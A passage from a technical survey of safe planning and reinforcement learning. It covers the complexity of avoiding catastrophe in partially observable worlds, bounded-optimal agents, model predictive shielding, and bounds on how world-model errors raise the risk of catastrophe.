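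Repeating the game makes a small difference in survival odds large. Suppose there are 100 clauses and the agent plays 500 rounds, each with a new secret clause. If some setting satisfies all the clauses, the agent can survive every round. If none does, it survives each round with probability at most 99%, and all 500 with probability at most 0.7%. An efficient algorithm that could estimate the best chance of survival to within 40 percentage points would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. In the worst case, even a planner with a perfect model cannot efficiently tell whether it can be completely safe or will almost certainly die.

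Even writing the plan down can be impossible in practice. An optimal policy may depend on the whole history, and with 10 actions and 10 observations there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. A policy that depends only on the latest observation is short, but Golowich and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In the tiger problem, an agent that remembers only its last signal faces at least a 15% risk whenever it opens a door.

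### Which safety questions a computer can answer

When there is no last step, there are questions about plans that no algorithm can answer. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved this using probabilistic finite automata. Such a machine reads a string of letters and moves at random among a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some string makes it accept with a probability above 1/2. A string can record the complete run of a computer program, and the machine can check the record with random tests, so an algorithm that decided this would also decide whether the program ever stops. The plan of an agent that observes nothing is a sequence of actions, like a string of letters, so the same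 limit applies to it.

Madani and his co-authors list avoiding a state among the objectives their result covers, but the answer depends on how safe the agent must be. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) studies two versions of the question that a computer can always answer.

One version is whether the agent can avoid catastrophe with certainty. If a catastrophe is possible, it happens after some finite number of steps and so has a positive probability. Avoiding it with probability 1 therefore means making it impossible, and the agent needs to know only which states are possible, not how likely they are. A computer can apply the deletion procedure from the rowing example to sets of possible states instead of single states. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*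 (2013) proves by induction over the passes that no strategy can guarantee safety when starting from anything that a procedure of this kind deletes. But 25 states form more than 33 million sets, and Chatterjee and colleagues report that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. The agent may also need exponential memory, whereas it needs none if it can see the state.

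In the tiger problem, the tiger could be behind either door no matter how often the agent listens. The agent can be certain of avoiding it only by never opening a door, which also means never winning the 10. This holds whether its hearing is 70%, 85% or 99.99% accurate, so an error about that accuracy does not affect the guarantee of safety. The guarantee can still fail if the model wrongly rules out a possible event, such as a skid on an icy bend.

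In *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon*, Dave, Faros and colleagues (2023) develop a similar approach for costs. Their agent knows only which disturbances are possible and minimises the largest total cost that could result. But they discount future costs, so a late catastrophe can still count for very little.

Chatterjee and colleagues also ask whether the agent has any chance of staying safe forever. This problem is EXPTIME-complete too, but tracking only which states are possible no longer gives the right answer. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be stable or unstable and looks the same either way. The stable version never fails, and the unstable one fails with a probability of 10% at each step, so the chance of permanent safety is 50%. But both versions remain possible as long as the machine runs, so someone who tracks only which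 states are possible sees a danger of failure at every step and wrongly concludes that the machine must eventually fail.

They show that in a finite world, an agent has a chance of surviving forever only if it might reach a state from which some strategy would be certain to keep it safe. Otherwise it faces at least some fixed risk over every sufficiently long stretch of time, so its chance of survival falls toward zero as time passes. The agent can survive without knowing that it has reached such a state, as long as it follows the right strategy from then on.

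The problem can become undecidable when it involves a threshold, such as whether the agent can survive with a probability above 1/2. To see why, suppose the agent feeds letters to a probabilistic automaton without seeing its state. The agent can stop at any time, after which it is permanently safe if the automaton accepts and dead if it does not. To prevent the agent from staying safe by never stopping, suppose also that each letter carries a 10% risk that a fair coin decides whether the agent survives instead. The coin contributes equally to both outcomes, so the agent's chance of survival can exceed 1/2 exactly when some string makes the automaton accept with a probability above 1/2. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a string exists.

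In this construction, a long string moves the chance of survival only very slightly away from 1/2, so the proof does not show that estimating the chance is impossible. The published claims on this point are broader. The 1999 paper extends its results to approximation, its later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, restricts the extension to undiscounted objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues cite the impossibility of approximation for POMDPs in general. It does hold for the probability of reaching a goal. The probability of avoiding a state forever, however, can be bracketed from both sides:

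- The best chance of surviving n steps is an upper bound, and it falls towards the true value as n grows.
- For a lower bound, let the agent act for n steps and then follow a strategy that is certain to be safe from some set of states. Its chance of survival is at least the probability that it is in that set.

The bounds converge because there are only finitely many sets of states, and each set without a certainly safe strategy carries some minimum risk. Once an agent's remaining risk is tiny, nearly all of its surviving probability must therefore be in a set that has such a strategy. So a computer can estimate the best chance of permanent survival to any chosen precision, although this may take an impractical amount of time. No algorithm can decide in every case whether that chance is above 1/2 or exactly 1/2, but this distinction rarely matters to an agent trying to survive.

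### When observations make planning easier

The hard cases above are extreme. Golowich and colleagues note that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions the agent receives no information about the hidden state. They ask what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, γ-observability, requires that for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Ob is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences, or twice the total variation distance. The condition therefore requires the observation distributions predicted by two beliefs to differ by at least γ times the difference between the beliefs. In the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 when listening is 85% accurate and 0.4 when it is 70% accurate. The condition does not restrict how the state changes, which helps because designers can often add sensors but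 can rarely change the dynamics.

For a problem with S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best expected reward in time

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where C is a constant. For a fixed γ, this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10²¹, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ, so the method is far better than exponential search but may still be too slow to use. The exponent also depends strongly on γ. It is more than nine times as large at γ = 0.4 as at γ = 0.7.

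The algorithm works because an agent in such a world can safely forget the distant past. If two agents start with different beliefs and then take the same actions and receive the same observations, their beliefs converge exponentially fast on average. A planner can therefore assume that the agent knew nothing a few steps ago and use only the most recent actions and observations. Forgetting would be dangerous if the agent's only sign that a bridge was unsafe came at the start. Observability rules out such cases because it requires later observations to keep supplying the information.

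But the beliefs converge only on average, and a particular observation can drive them further apart. A rare history in which the shortened memory misleads the agent hardly affects the expected reward, but it may end in catastrophe. The algorithm also assumes the model is correct, so in the tiger problem with the wrong accuracy, it would recommend opening the door at the same mistaken point.

A problem can fail this condition even when every pair of states looks different. Suppose a machine has two switches and is in danger when they disagree. At each step, a display names one switch, chosen at random, and shows its position. Any two of the four combinations give different display probabilities. But an agent that is sure the switches agree, and thinks both on and both off equally likely, expects exactly the same displays as one that is sure they disagree and thinks either switch equally likely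 to be the one that is on. For these two beliefs the left side of the condition is 0, so γ = 0. Assuming that satisfiability problems take exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when only pairs of states look different, and that even observable problems have no general polynomial-time algorithm.

Dobson and colleagues have since weakened the condition to ρ-decodability, which requires a rule that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The machine with two switches satisfies it with ρ = 1/2, because each display leaves two possible combinations. Every γ-observable problem is ρ-decodable with ρ at least γ²/9. A computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

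For a fixed ρ, planning again takes quasi-polynomial time. If the agent guesses at every step, at least one of its recent guesses is very likely to be right, and everything before that guess becomes irrelevant. The agent does not know which guess was right, but it can plan with a probability for each possibility. Unlike the earlier method, this one does not require beliefs to converge, but Dobson and colleagues report that the earlier method has a better running time for observable problems with many steps.

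### Learning a world that is only partly visible

So far the agent has known the probabilities. If it has to learn them, uninformative observations create a separate difficulty. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a combination lock. At each step, one action keeps the agent on the right path and all the others put it permanently on the wrong one. Both paths look the same until the end. With 10 actions at each of six steps, the agent has to try up to a million sequences, because a failed sequence gives no hint about which step was wrong.

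Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called α-weakly revealing. The matrix of observation probabilities must have a smallest singular value of at least α, so that, again, different mixtures of states produce measurably different observations. Their algorithm keeps all the models that fit its data almost as well as the best one, picks the model with the highest achievable reward, follows the best policy for that model and adds the result to its data. The number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem and 1/α, and in proportion to 1/ε². They prove that some polynomial dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. If single observations reveal too little, sequences of m observations may be enough, but the number of episodes needed may then grow exponentially with m. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable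 Markov Games* (2022) extends the condition to several agents.

This result bounds the number of episodes, but the computation is still exponential in the worst case. It also assumes that every episode starts afresh. The algorithm treats an episode that ends in disaster as one more piece of data, and because it is optimistic, it tries dangerous actions until the evidence counts against them.

### Whether rare dangerous states meet the conditions

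All these conditions apply to every state, including those the agent almost never enters, so a single well-hidden danger can determine γ or α for the whole problem. Suppose a warning light comes on in 1% of inspections of a cracked bridge and never for a sound one. Then γ is 0.01 and 1/γ⁴ is 100 million, which makes the running time of Golowich and colleagues' algorithm meaningless in practice. For learning, α is about 0.007, and the guarantee requires more episodes as α gets smaller. The inspections also reveal little. If 1 in 1,000 bridges is cracked, 100 inspections without a warning reduce the chance of a crack only to about 1 in 2,700.

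Decodability looks better here because there are only two states. A coin toss identifies the right one half the time, so ρ is at least 1/2 even if the light is broken. A computer can then find a nearly optimal plan quickly, but the plan cannot use information that the sensor does not provide, so every available plan may still be dangerous.

The guarantees also concern expected reward, but a designer can turn them into guarantees about survival by giving the agent a reward of 1 if it is alive at the end and 0 otherwise. This works only if survival can be observed at the end, because rewards in these models depend only on observations. The error ε is then the shortfall in the chance of survival. With 100 states and 100 steps, reducing ε from 1% to one in a million raises log(SH/ε) from 13.8 to 23.0, so the planning exponent grows by two thirds. The number of episodes needed for learning grows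 with 1/ε², so the same reduction takes about 100 million times as many episodes, and the agent dies in some of them.

The designer of an agent can avoid the condition by leaving the crack out of the model. If the agent crosses one bridge and the crack is present in 1 in 1,000 cases, the omission lowers its chance of survival by at most 0.1 percentage points. The simpler model is a good approximation for most purposes, but that loss is 1,000 times too large for an agent that must keep its risk below one in a million.

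## Acting with too little time to plan: 1991 to 2024

An agent that sees the whole state, knows the true transition rule and has all the control it needs can still crash if it finds the right action too late. The economist Herbert Simon raised this problem in 1955. The standard theory of choice assumed that people pick the best available option, regardless of the effort needed to find it. Simon proposed that they examine options until one meets a preset threshold, a strategy he later named satisficing. An agent that only wants to survive can accept any option that isn't fatal, but it may still run out of time before it finds one. If each option has a 10% chance of being safe, an agent with time to examine 20 options will find no safe one 12% of the time.

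Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that Simon's work helped to describe real decision-makers but gave no general method for designing one. AI researchers tried to supply such a method by studying two questions: which computations an agent should run before it acts, and which program its designer should install.

### Choosing which computations to run

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent treat each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. The benefit is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, so a computation that cannot change the decision is worth nothing, however much the agent learns from it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, write this choice as an MDP whose state is the list of results so far. At each step, the agent either runs another computation at a cost c, or stops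 and takes the action with the highest estimated utility. If N is the number of computations and μᵢ is the estimated utility of action i when the agent stops, the agent tries to maximise

E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN]

They prove that the best policy runs, on average, at most G/c computations, where G is the expected gain from learning the true utility of every action and c is the utility lost to each computation.

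One of their examples can be applied to an agent with two escape routes. The agent would survive the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, which it considers equally likely. Suppose it gains 1 for surviving and loses 0.001 for each simulation of the second route. Knowing the second route's true survival probability would raise the agent's chance of survival from 50% to 58.3%, so the best policy runs at most 83 simulations on average.

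Russell and Wefald's practical rule assumes that the agent can run at most one more computation. An agent following this rule in the example stops after one simulation, because a second could at most bring the evidence back to a tie, and it picks the worse route a third of the time. The best policy continues until successes and failures differ by five, which takes about 14 simulations, and picks the worse route 3% of the time. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy always continues when Russell and Wefald's rule does, but the rule often stops too early. This matters for rare dangers, because many simulations together may reveal a flaw in a plan even though no single one seems worth running.

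They also criticise UCT, a popular method for searching game trees. UCT borrows its rule from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, who loses real money on every bad trial and so learns to avoid machines that look poor. A simulated crash does no more harm than a simulated success, so an agent has less reason to avoid simulating actions that look bad. On a small 9×9 Go board, a program that chose its first simulated moves by the value of information won up to 64% of its games against UCT. Deeper in the tree it still used UCT, because the theory did not cover those choices. A later paper, *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), explains that these choices are harder because a computation in a tree can also open up further computations.

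A constant penalty per computation suits a passenger who keeps a taxi waiting, but not the braking car. At 20 m/s, with the obstacle 60 m away and a braking distance of 40 m, the car can compute for one second and still stop in time, but any longer causes a crash. Hay and colleagues note that a designer can handle deadlines by including the time in the state. An agent that runs out of time has then made a mistake only if, given what it knew, its last computations were worth less than the added risk of being late. But the theory does not count the time the agent takes to work out what a computation is worth.

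### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian respond to this problem by comparing programs instead of computations. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if it is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

V is the expected utility of running program l on M, including the effects of any delay. A chess program that searches every game to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time. It doesn't meet the definition, because many other programs for the same machine would score better. Some program must meet the definition, but finding it may be hopeless. The number of different programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits.

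Under this standard, an agent that runs out of time is at fault only if another program for the same machine would do better on average. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore still die. If thinking longer would save it in one situation in 1,000 but kill it in ten others, the best program acts quickly, even though the agent then dies in that one situation.

Russell and Subramanian find the best programs for a simple case in which an agent has three decision procedures. These take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known, the agent should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected quality of 0.25, the same as running the 5-second procedure alone. But running both leaves the agent with no answer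 at the deadline in 20% of cases, compared with 50% for the 5-second procedure alone. If a poor answer costs a little money and no answer is fatal, running both is much better, and the designer has to write that difference in outcomes into the utility function.

A default action that takes no time removes the remaining 20%. The paper's example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and jams if it has not dealt with one letter when the next arrives. The machine can always send a letter to a reject bin at once, and the arrival of the next letter serves as a warning, so it never jams. In simulations, a sequence of progressively slower and more accurate readers scored about 7% higher than the best single reader. The paper does not treat the case without a warning, in which the agent would be "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff".

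An agent that does not know its deadline can use a universal program that runs procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more time units in turn. On a fast enough machine, this program does at least as well as the best program for any one pattern of deadlines. In the paper's simple example, the machine has to be four times as fast. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors like this, but they matter when an agent has to act in time, as a driver does because the car keeps moving while he thinks. The analysis does not cover agents that rewrite their own programs.

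### The cost of looking ahead

Both approaches leave open how much computation a good decision requires. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, an agent that plans only H steps ahead can lose at most

γ^H · R_max/(1 − γ)

This is the most that all the later rewards could add. Since R_max/(1 − γ) is also the highest possible value of any plan, the loss is at most a fraction γ^H of that maximum. To keep this fraction below 1%, an agent with γ = 0.9 needs to look 44 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.99 needs to look 459. With two actions per step, a full search of 459 steps covers 2^459, or about 10^138, sequences, even if nothing is random. If there are few enough states to list, as with the 25 cells of the river, the agent can instead work backwards through them one step at a time. Most practical problems have too many states for that, and hidden states make planning harder still.

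The bound applies to value, and a catastrophe just beyond the horizon barely reduces that value. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns the maximum reward for 459 steps and then dies loses less than 1% of the highest possible value. An agent that replans at every step will see the catastrophe as it approaches, but perhaps too late, like the rower who looks only two steps ahead.

The horizon needed for safety depends on how long before a catastrophe the dead ends begin, not on the discount factor. The rower in lane 5 of row 5 has to look five steps ahead to see that he must row towards the bank immediately. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 4 seconds to stop, so if it makes ten decisions a second, it needs a horizon of about 41 steps. A much longer horizon does not make the car safer, and when the model is wrong, a shorter one can give better decisions.

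Random outcomes make a search tree grow faster, because each action can lead to many states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a planner with a simulator can ignore most of these states. The planner draws a fixed number of possible next states for each action and does the same from each of those states. It then works back up the tree, averaging the results for each action and taking the best action at every level. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states, even if there are infinitely many, but the work grows exponentially with depth. With 2 actions and 10 samples per action, a tree of depth 5 has 20^5, or 3.2 million, end points, and a tree of depth 10 has about 10 trillion.

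No planner that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. In a combination lock like the one described earlier, with two actions at each of H steps and nothing to mark the right path before the end, the planner must try about half of the 2^H sequences on average, even if it can see every state. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that, for problems without randomness, any learning algorithm may need to try about half of all sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one.

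Sparse sampling is also better at estimating average reward than at finding rare disasters. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal outcome, ten samples of it will miss that outcome about 99% of the time. Missing it changes the estimated value very little, so the plan can still be close to optimal. The planner needs about 3,000 samples of the action to have a 95% chance of seeing the fatal outcome. With 3,000 samples of each action at every node, a tree of depth 5 has nearly 10^19 end points.

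### How much search common problems need

Learning programs succeed at many games that these worst cases suggest are hopeless. To explain why, Laidlaw and colleagues study a simple planner that tries every sequence of the first k actions, follows each with m runs of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With A actions to choose from, each decision uses A^k · m runs. They define the effective horizon as

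H = k + log_A m

for the choice of k and m that makes H smallest while still giving at least an even chance of finding the best policy. (The quantity 1/(1 − γ) has the same name but depends only on the discount factor.) With three actions, k = 2 and m = 81, for example, H is 6, so each decision takes as many runs as an exhaustive search six steps deep. Over an episode of T steps, the planner needs T²A^H steps of experience, whereas the worst case requires roughly T·A^T/2.

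They calculated the effective horizon, H, for 155 problems without randomness, including shortened Atari games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent plays optimally if it always takes the action that gives the best average result when all later actions are random. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 95 of the problems within five million training steps, including 80 of the 104. Step counts predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The typical prediction from H was off by a factor of 31, and the typical worst-case prediction by a factor of 72 billion. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, and PPO learned to play optimally in under 1.5 million training steps, while the worst-case formula predicts about 10^25.

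These results show that many common test problems need much less search than the worst case. Problems with catastrophes may need more. Random play from a dead end always finishes in catastrophe if it runs for long enough, so in a world without chance the planner will not mistake a dead end for safety. But it may wrongly treat a position as a dead end when the way out is hard to find by random play. Suppose the only way out is a ledge where the agent must choose correctly between two moves ten times in a row. On average, one random run in 1,024 survives, so there is a 91% chance that 100 runs will all end in a fall, and the ledge will then look as hopeless as any other route. The planner needs about 710 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one survive.

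Like the learning guarantee of Liu and colleagues, the effective horizon assumes that the agent can start again after a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues also leave random environments to future work, so their measure does not yet cover small probabilities of disaster.

### When the default action is fatal

An agent that has no time to search does whatever it does by default. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, measure deliberation by how far it moves the agent away from that default. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the agent chooses action x without thinking and U(x) the action's utility. The agent picks probabilities p(x) that maximise

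Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The second sum is the information needed to turn the default into the new behaviour, and 1/β is its price. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^{βU(x)} / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0, the agent simply follows its default, and as β grows without limit, it always takes the best action.

Suppose a driver is heading for an obstacle. By default, the driver carries on 99% of the time and brakes the other 1%. Carrying on is fatal and has a utility of 0, while braking has a utility of 1.

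| β | Chance of a crash | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 40% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.45% | 6.57 |
| 20 | 1 in 4.9 million | 6.64 |

A crash remains possible at every finite β, but reducing its risk from 0.45% to less than one in a million takes only 0.07 more bits of information. Raising the stakes has the same effect as raising β, since only the product of β and the difference in utility matters. If survival had a utility of 10 instead of 1, the driver at β = 2 would be as safe as the one at β = 20 in the table.

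The number of bits a choice takes is a poor measure of how long it takes, though. Ortega and Braun also describe an agent that draws options at random from its default and keeps the best one until its time runs out, where β corresponds to the number of draws. The driver fails to consider braking in m draws with probability 0.99^m, so he needs 1,375 draws to bring that risk below one in a million. If his default included braking only one time in a million, choosing it would take about 20 bits instead of 6.6, but about a million draws on average instead of 100. An agent cut off after a fixed number of draws is also no safer when more is at stake. Ortega and Braun leave to future work how the bits in their model relate to the running time of algorithms.

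Changing the default helps far more. If the driver brakes 99% of the time without thinking, his risk is 1% at β = 0 and about 0.007% at β = 5, instead of 40%. The designer then does the planning in advance and must know which default is safe. Braking is appropriate for a stationary obstacle ahead, but it may be fatal on a railway crossing.

### Keeping a way out

A short-sighted agent can use this idea in varying situations if it checks, before each action, that a safe default will still work afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) applies this principle in a controller that combines a learned policy, which is trained to maximize reward and may be unsafe, with a backup policy, such as full braking. At each step, the controller simulates the learned policy's next action followed by the backup policy. If the backup policy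 reaches a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps, the controller takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy.

The proof of safety is by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup works from it. If the agent starts in a recoverable state, every action it takes either leads to another recoverable state or continues a recovery known to work.

The method avoids exponential search because it tests only one continuation. The car that makes ten decisions a second has to simulate about 41 steps of braking, whereas a search over two actions at each step would cover about two trillion sequences. But the method may rule out some safe states, because it counts a state as recoverable only if one particular policy succeeds from it. If the rower's backup is to row towards the near bank at every step, it works from all 15 safe cells on the water, so he rules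 out none of them. If he has only tested a slower recovery, with one stroke every second step, it works from 9 of them, and he has to keep out of the other 6.

The backup can also keep the agent from making progress. A robot that brakes whenever its learned policy heads for an obstacle may stay in front of it forever. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues add a planner that takes over when the check fails. It looks for the n-step sequence that earns the most reward while passing only through recoverable states, and uses the learned policy's estimates for the rewards after that. If it finds none, the agent falls back on the original backup. They prove that the expected loss of reward from these recoveries shrinks in proportion to γ^n, provided the planner can draw unlimited samples. The planning horizon affects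 only how much reward is lost, because the backup provides the safety.

They tested this with n = 5 on 13 simulated tasks, eight of which had moving obstacles. On those eight, the safety check overruled the learned policy about 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for Bastani's method. (These averages come from the per-task results and match the paper's reported 76% reduction, although its text gives 24.7 and 124.1.) In the hardest task, a robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls around its goal. In one version, the new method earned an average return of 13.0, while Bastani's earned −0.9 because the robot rarely got past the first wall. Three learning methods that only penalised or limited collisions during training earned negative returns on all eight tasks, and two of them averaged at least one collision per episode on each task.

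The proof assumes a deterministic world, a perfect model and a safe resting state, which a car has but an aircraft in flight lacks. The planner's running time is another practical limit. When the safety check failed, planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 8 m. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this time considerably. Until then, a real vehicle would have to add the distance travelled during this delay to its stopping distance or start the backup while it plans.

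Other researchers have adapted the method to uncertain dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random outcomes, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a recovery policy with a statistical model of the dynamics. A wrong model is dangerous because the controller uses it to decide whether the backup will work. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, as the driver did in the earlier example, the car can pass every check and still hit the obstacle.

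## How errors in the world model become errors in decisions: 2002 to 2026

The harm a wrong model can do depends on the size of its errors and the number of steps the plan covers. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave the standard bound, known as the simulation lemma. It compares a policy's value in the real world with its value in a model that has the same rewards but a different transition rule.

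### The simulation lemma

Let ε be the largest model error in any state and for any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Then for every policy and every state s,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεR_max/(1 − γ)²

where V̂ is the value in the model. (Kearns and Singh limited the error in each predicted probability separately. Sham Kakade and colleagues replaced this a year later with one limit on the whole distribution.)

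The proof looks one step ahead. Let D be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong next states, and each wrong state can change the later rewards by at most R_max/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. In addition, the value of whichever state comes next can differ by up to D between model and world. Both effects are one step away, so γ reduces them:

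D ≤ γεR_max/(1 − γ) + γD

Solving for D gives the bound. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in it twice, because a longer horizon means more steps at which the model can be wrong and more later rewards that each error can affect.

At γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and R_max = 1, the two values differ by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose twice as much, since it may overrate that policy by 9.9 and underrate the actual best one by 9.9. Its loss is therefore at most 2γεR_max/(1 − γ)², or 19.8. An agent whose model misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step may lose almost a fifth of the highest possible value.

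The lemma counts some errors more than once. It adds a new error of ε at every step, even if model and world have already parted, and over a long run these errors can add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap, the share of probability on which the two state distributions agree. The overlap starts at 1 and keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its size at each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)^t. Model and world can disagree only about rewards outside the overlap. Adding these up over all steps gives

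|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ R_max · [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

For the numbers above, this bound is 9.0 instead of 9.9. Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound can hold in general. Their example compares two versions of a world. The first has one state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The second adds a probability ε at each step of moving permanently to a second state with no reward. The worst model error of a given size is thus one that leaves out a small, constant risk of catastrophe.

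### The chance of catastrophe

The overlap also limits how wrong the model can be about catastrophe. An agent can't leave a catastrophic state, so the chance of reaching one within H steps equals the chance of being in one after H steps. Two distributions that share at least (1 − ε)^H of their probability cannot disagree about any event by more than the remainder:

|P(catastrophe within H steps) − P̂(catastrophe within H steps)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

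With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, a plan that never fails in the model may fail 9.5% of the time in the real environment. The table gives the three bounds for other errors, with γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

| Model error ε | Value, simulation lemma | Value, tight bound | Chance of catastrophe in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 63% |
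| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 | 99.4% |

The original lemma is nearly exact for small errors. Above an error of about 0.01, it is uninformative because the value cannot exceed 100 anyway, but the tight bound is still informative. Neither improvement helps much with survival. At an error of 0.01, the best possible guarantee for a plan that looks safe is a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

The same error can reduce total reward by a smaller proportion than it reduces the chance of survival, because an agent that dies halfway keeps what it has earned. Without discounting, an agent with ε = 0.001 loses at most 4.8 of the 100 rewards available in 100 steps, while its chance of survival may fall by up to 9.5%. Over longer runs, the bound on the chance of catastrophe rises towards 100% for any error above zero.

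Keeping this added risk below one in a million over 10,000 steps requires an ε below about 1 in 10 billion. An agent cannot establish that ε is this small by counting successes. If an action has succeeded n times in a row, the agent can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about 30 billion successful trials of one action in one state. Confidence at this level has to come from another source, such as the physics of brakes.

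But the bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. As in the tiger problem, a plan that cannot fail in the model can fail in reality only through an event to which the model gives zero probability. Suppose a model gives a skid a probability of 1% when the true probability is 20%. The model error is 0.19, but a plan that is safe with or without a skid remains safe. For such plans, ε can be the largest true probability per step of an event to which the model gives zero probability.

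### Why planners find the errors in their models

These bounds use the largest error in any state, but a learning program can usually measure only its average error on the data it has collected. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma for this case, which adds a second term that grows very quickly with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin. At γ = 0.99, raising the probability of one action from 50% to about 50.25% is enough for the bound to reach the highest possible value, so it guarantees nothing about a policy that behaves noticeably differently.

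*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which a model with a small average error leads to a bad policy. The old policy leads to a region where the agent earns 1 at every step. It hardly ever takes the action that leads to another region, where all rewards are negative. A model trained on the old policy's experience has almost no information about the bad region and wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of it. If the old policy spends one step in 10,000 there, even a model that is completely wrong about the region has an average error of only 0.0001. But the best policy in the model goes straight to the bad region for the reward of 20, and the agent receives negative rewards instead.

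A planner can have this problem even if its model is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, of which 10 are safe and 990 are dangerous, and its model misclassifies 1% of the dangerous ones as safe. The model is right about 99% of all plans, but about half of the 20 or so it classifies as safe are dangerous. If those dangerous plans also have higher predicted rewards, as shortcuts often do, the agent will choose one of them every time. An agent that searches more plans will also find more of these misclassified ones.

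One remedy is to let the agent act, collect data on what happens and correct the model. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) treats this as a game between two players. One picks the policy that does best in the model, and the other fits the model to the data this policy produces. The paper proves that when neither player can improve much, the policy is close to the best possible in the real world, provided the model also predicts where the best policy would lead.

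The game corrects a dangerous model error only after the policy has encountered it. A self-driving car must predict which actions lead to a crash, but the records of a careful driver contain few examples. Rajeswaran and colleagues remark that the car should not need an accurate model of the different ways it might tumble and crash. That is true only of what happens after a crash has begun, since the outcome is equally bad.

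Delgrange and colleagues instead limit how fast the policy may change. Each update can multiply an action's probability by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action that the agent takes 0.1% of the time needs at least 16 updates to exceed 50%. Meanwhile, the agent occasionally visits the doubtful region and improves its model. They report that an algorithm based on this idea matched or exceeded PPO's results on a set of 57 Atari games. "Safe" in their paper means that a new policy is not substantially worse than the last one. The approach works well if the doubtful region only gives low rewards, but if the region is fatal, a single visit ends the agent's learning.

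### When no candidate model is right

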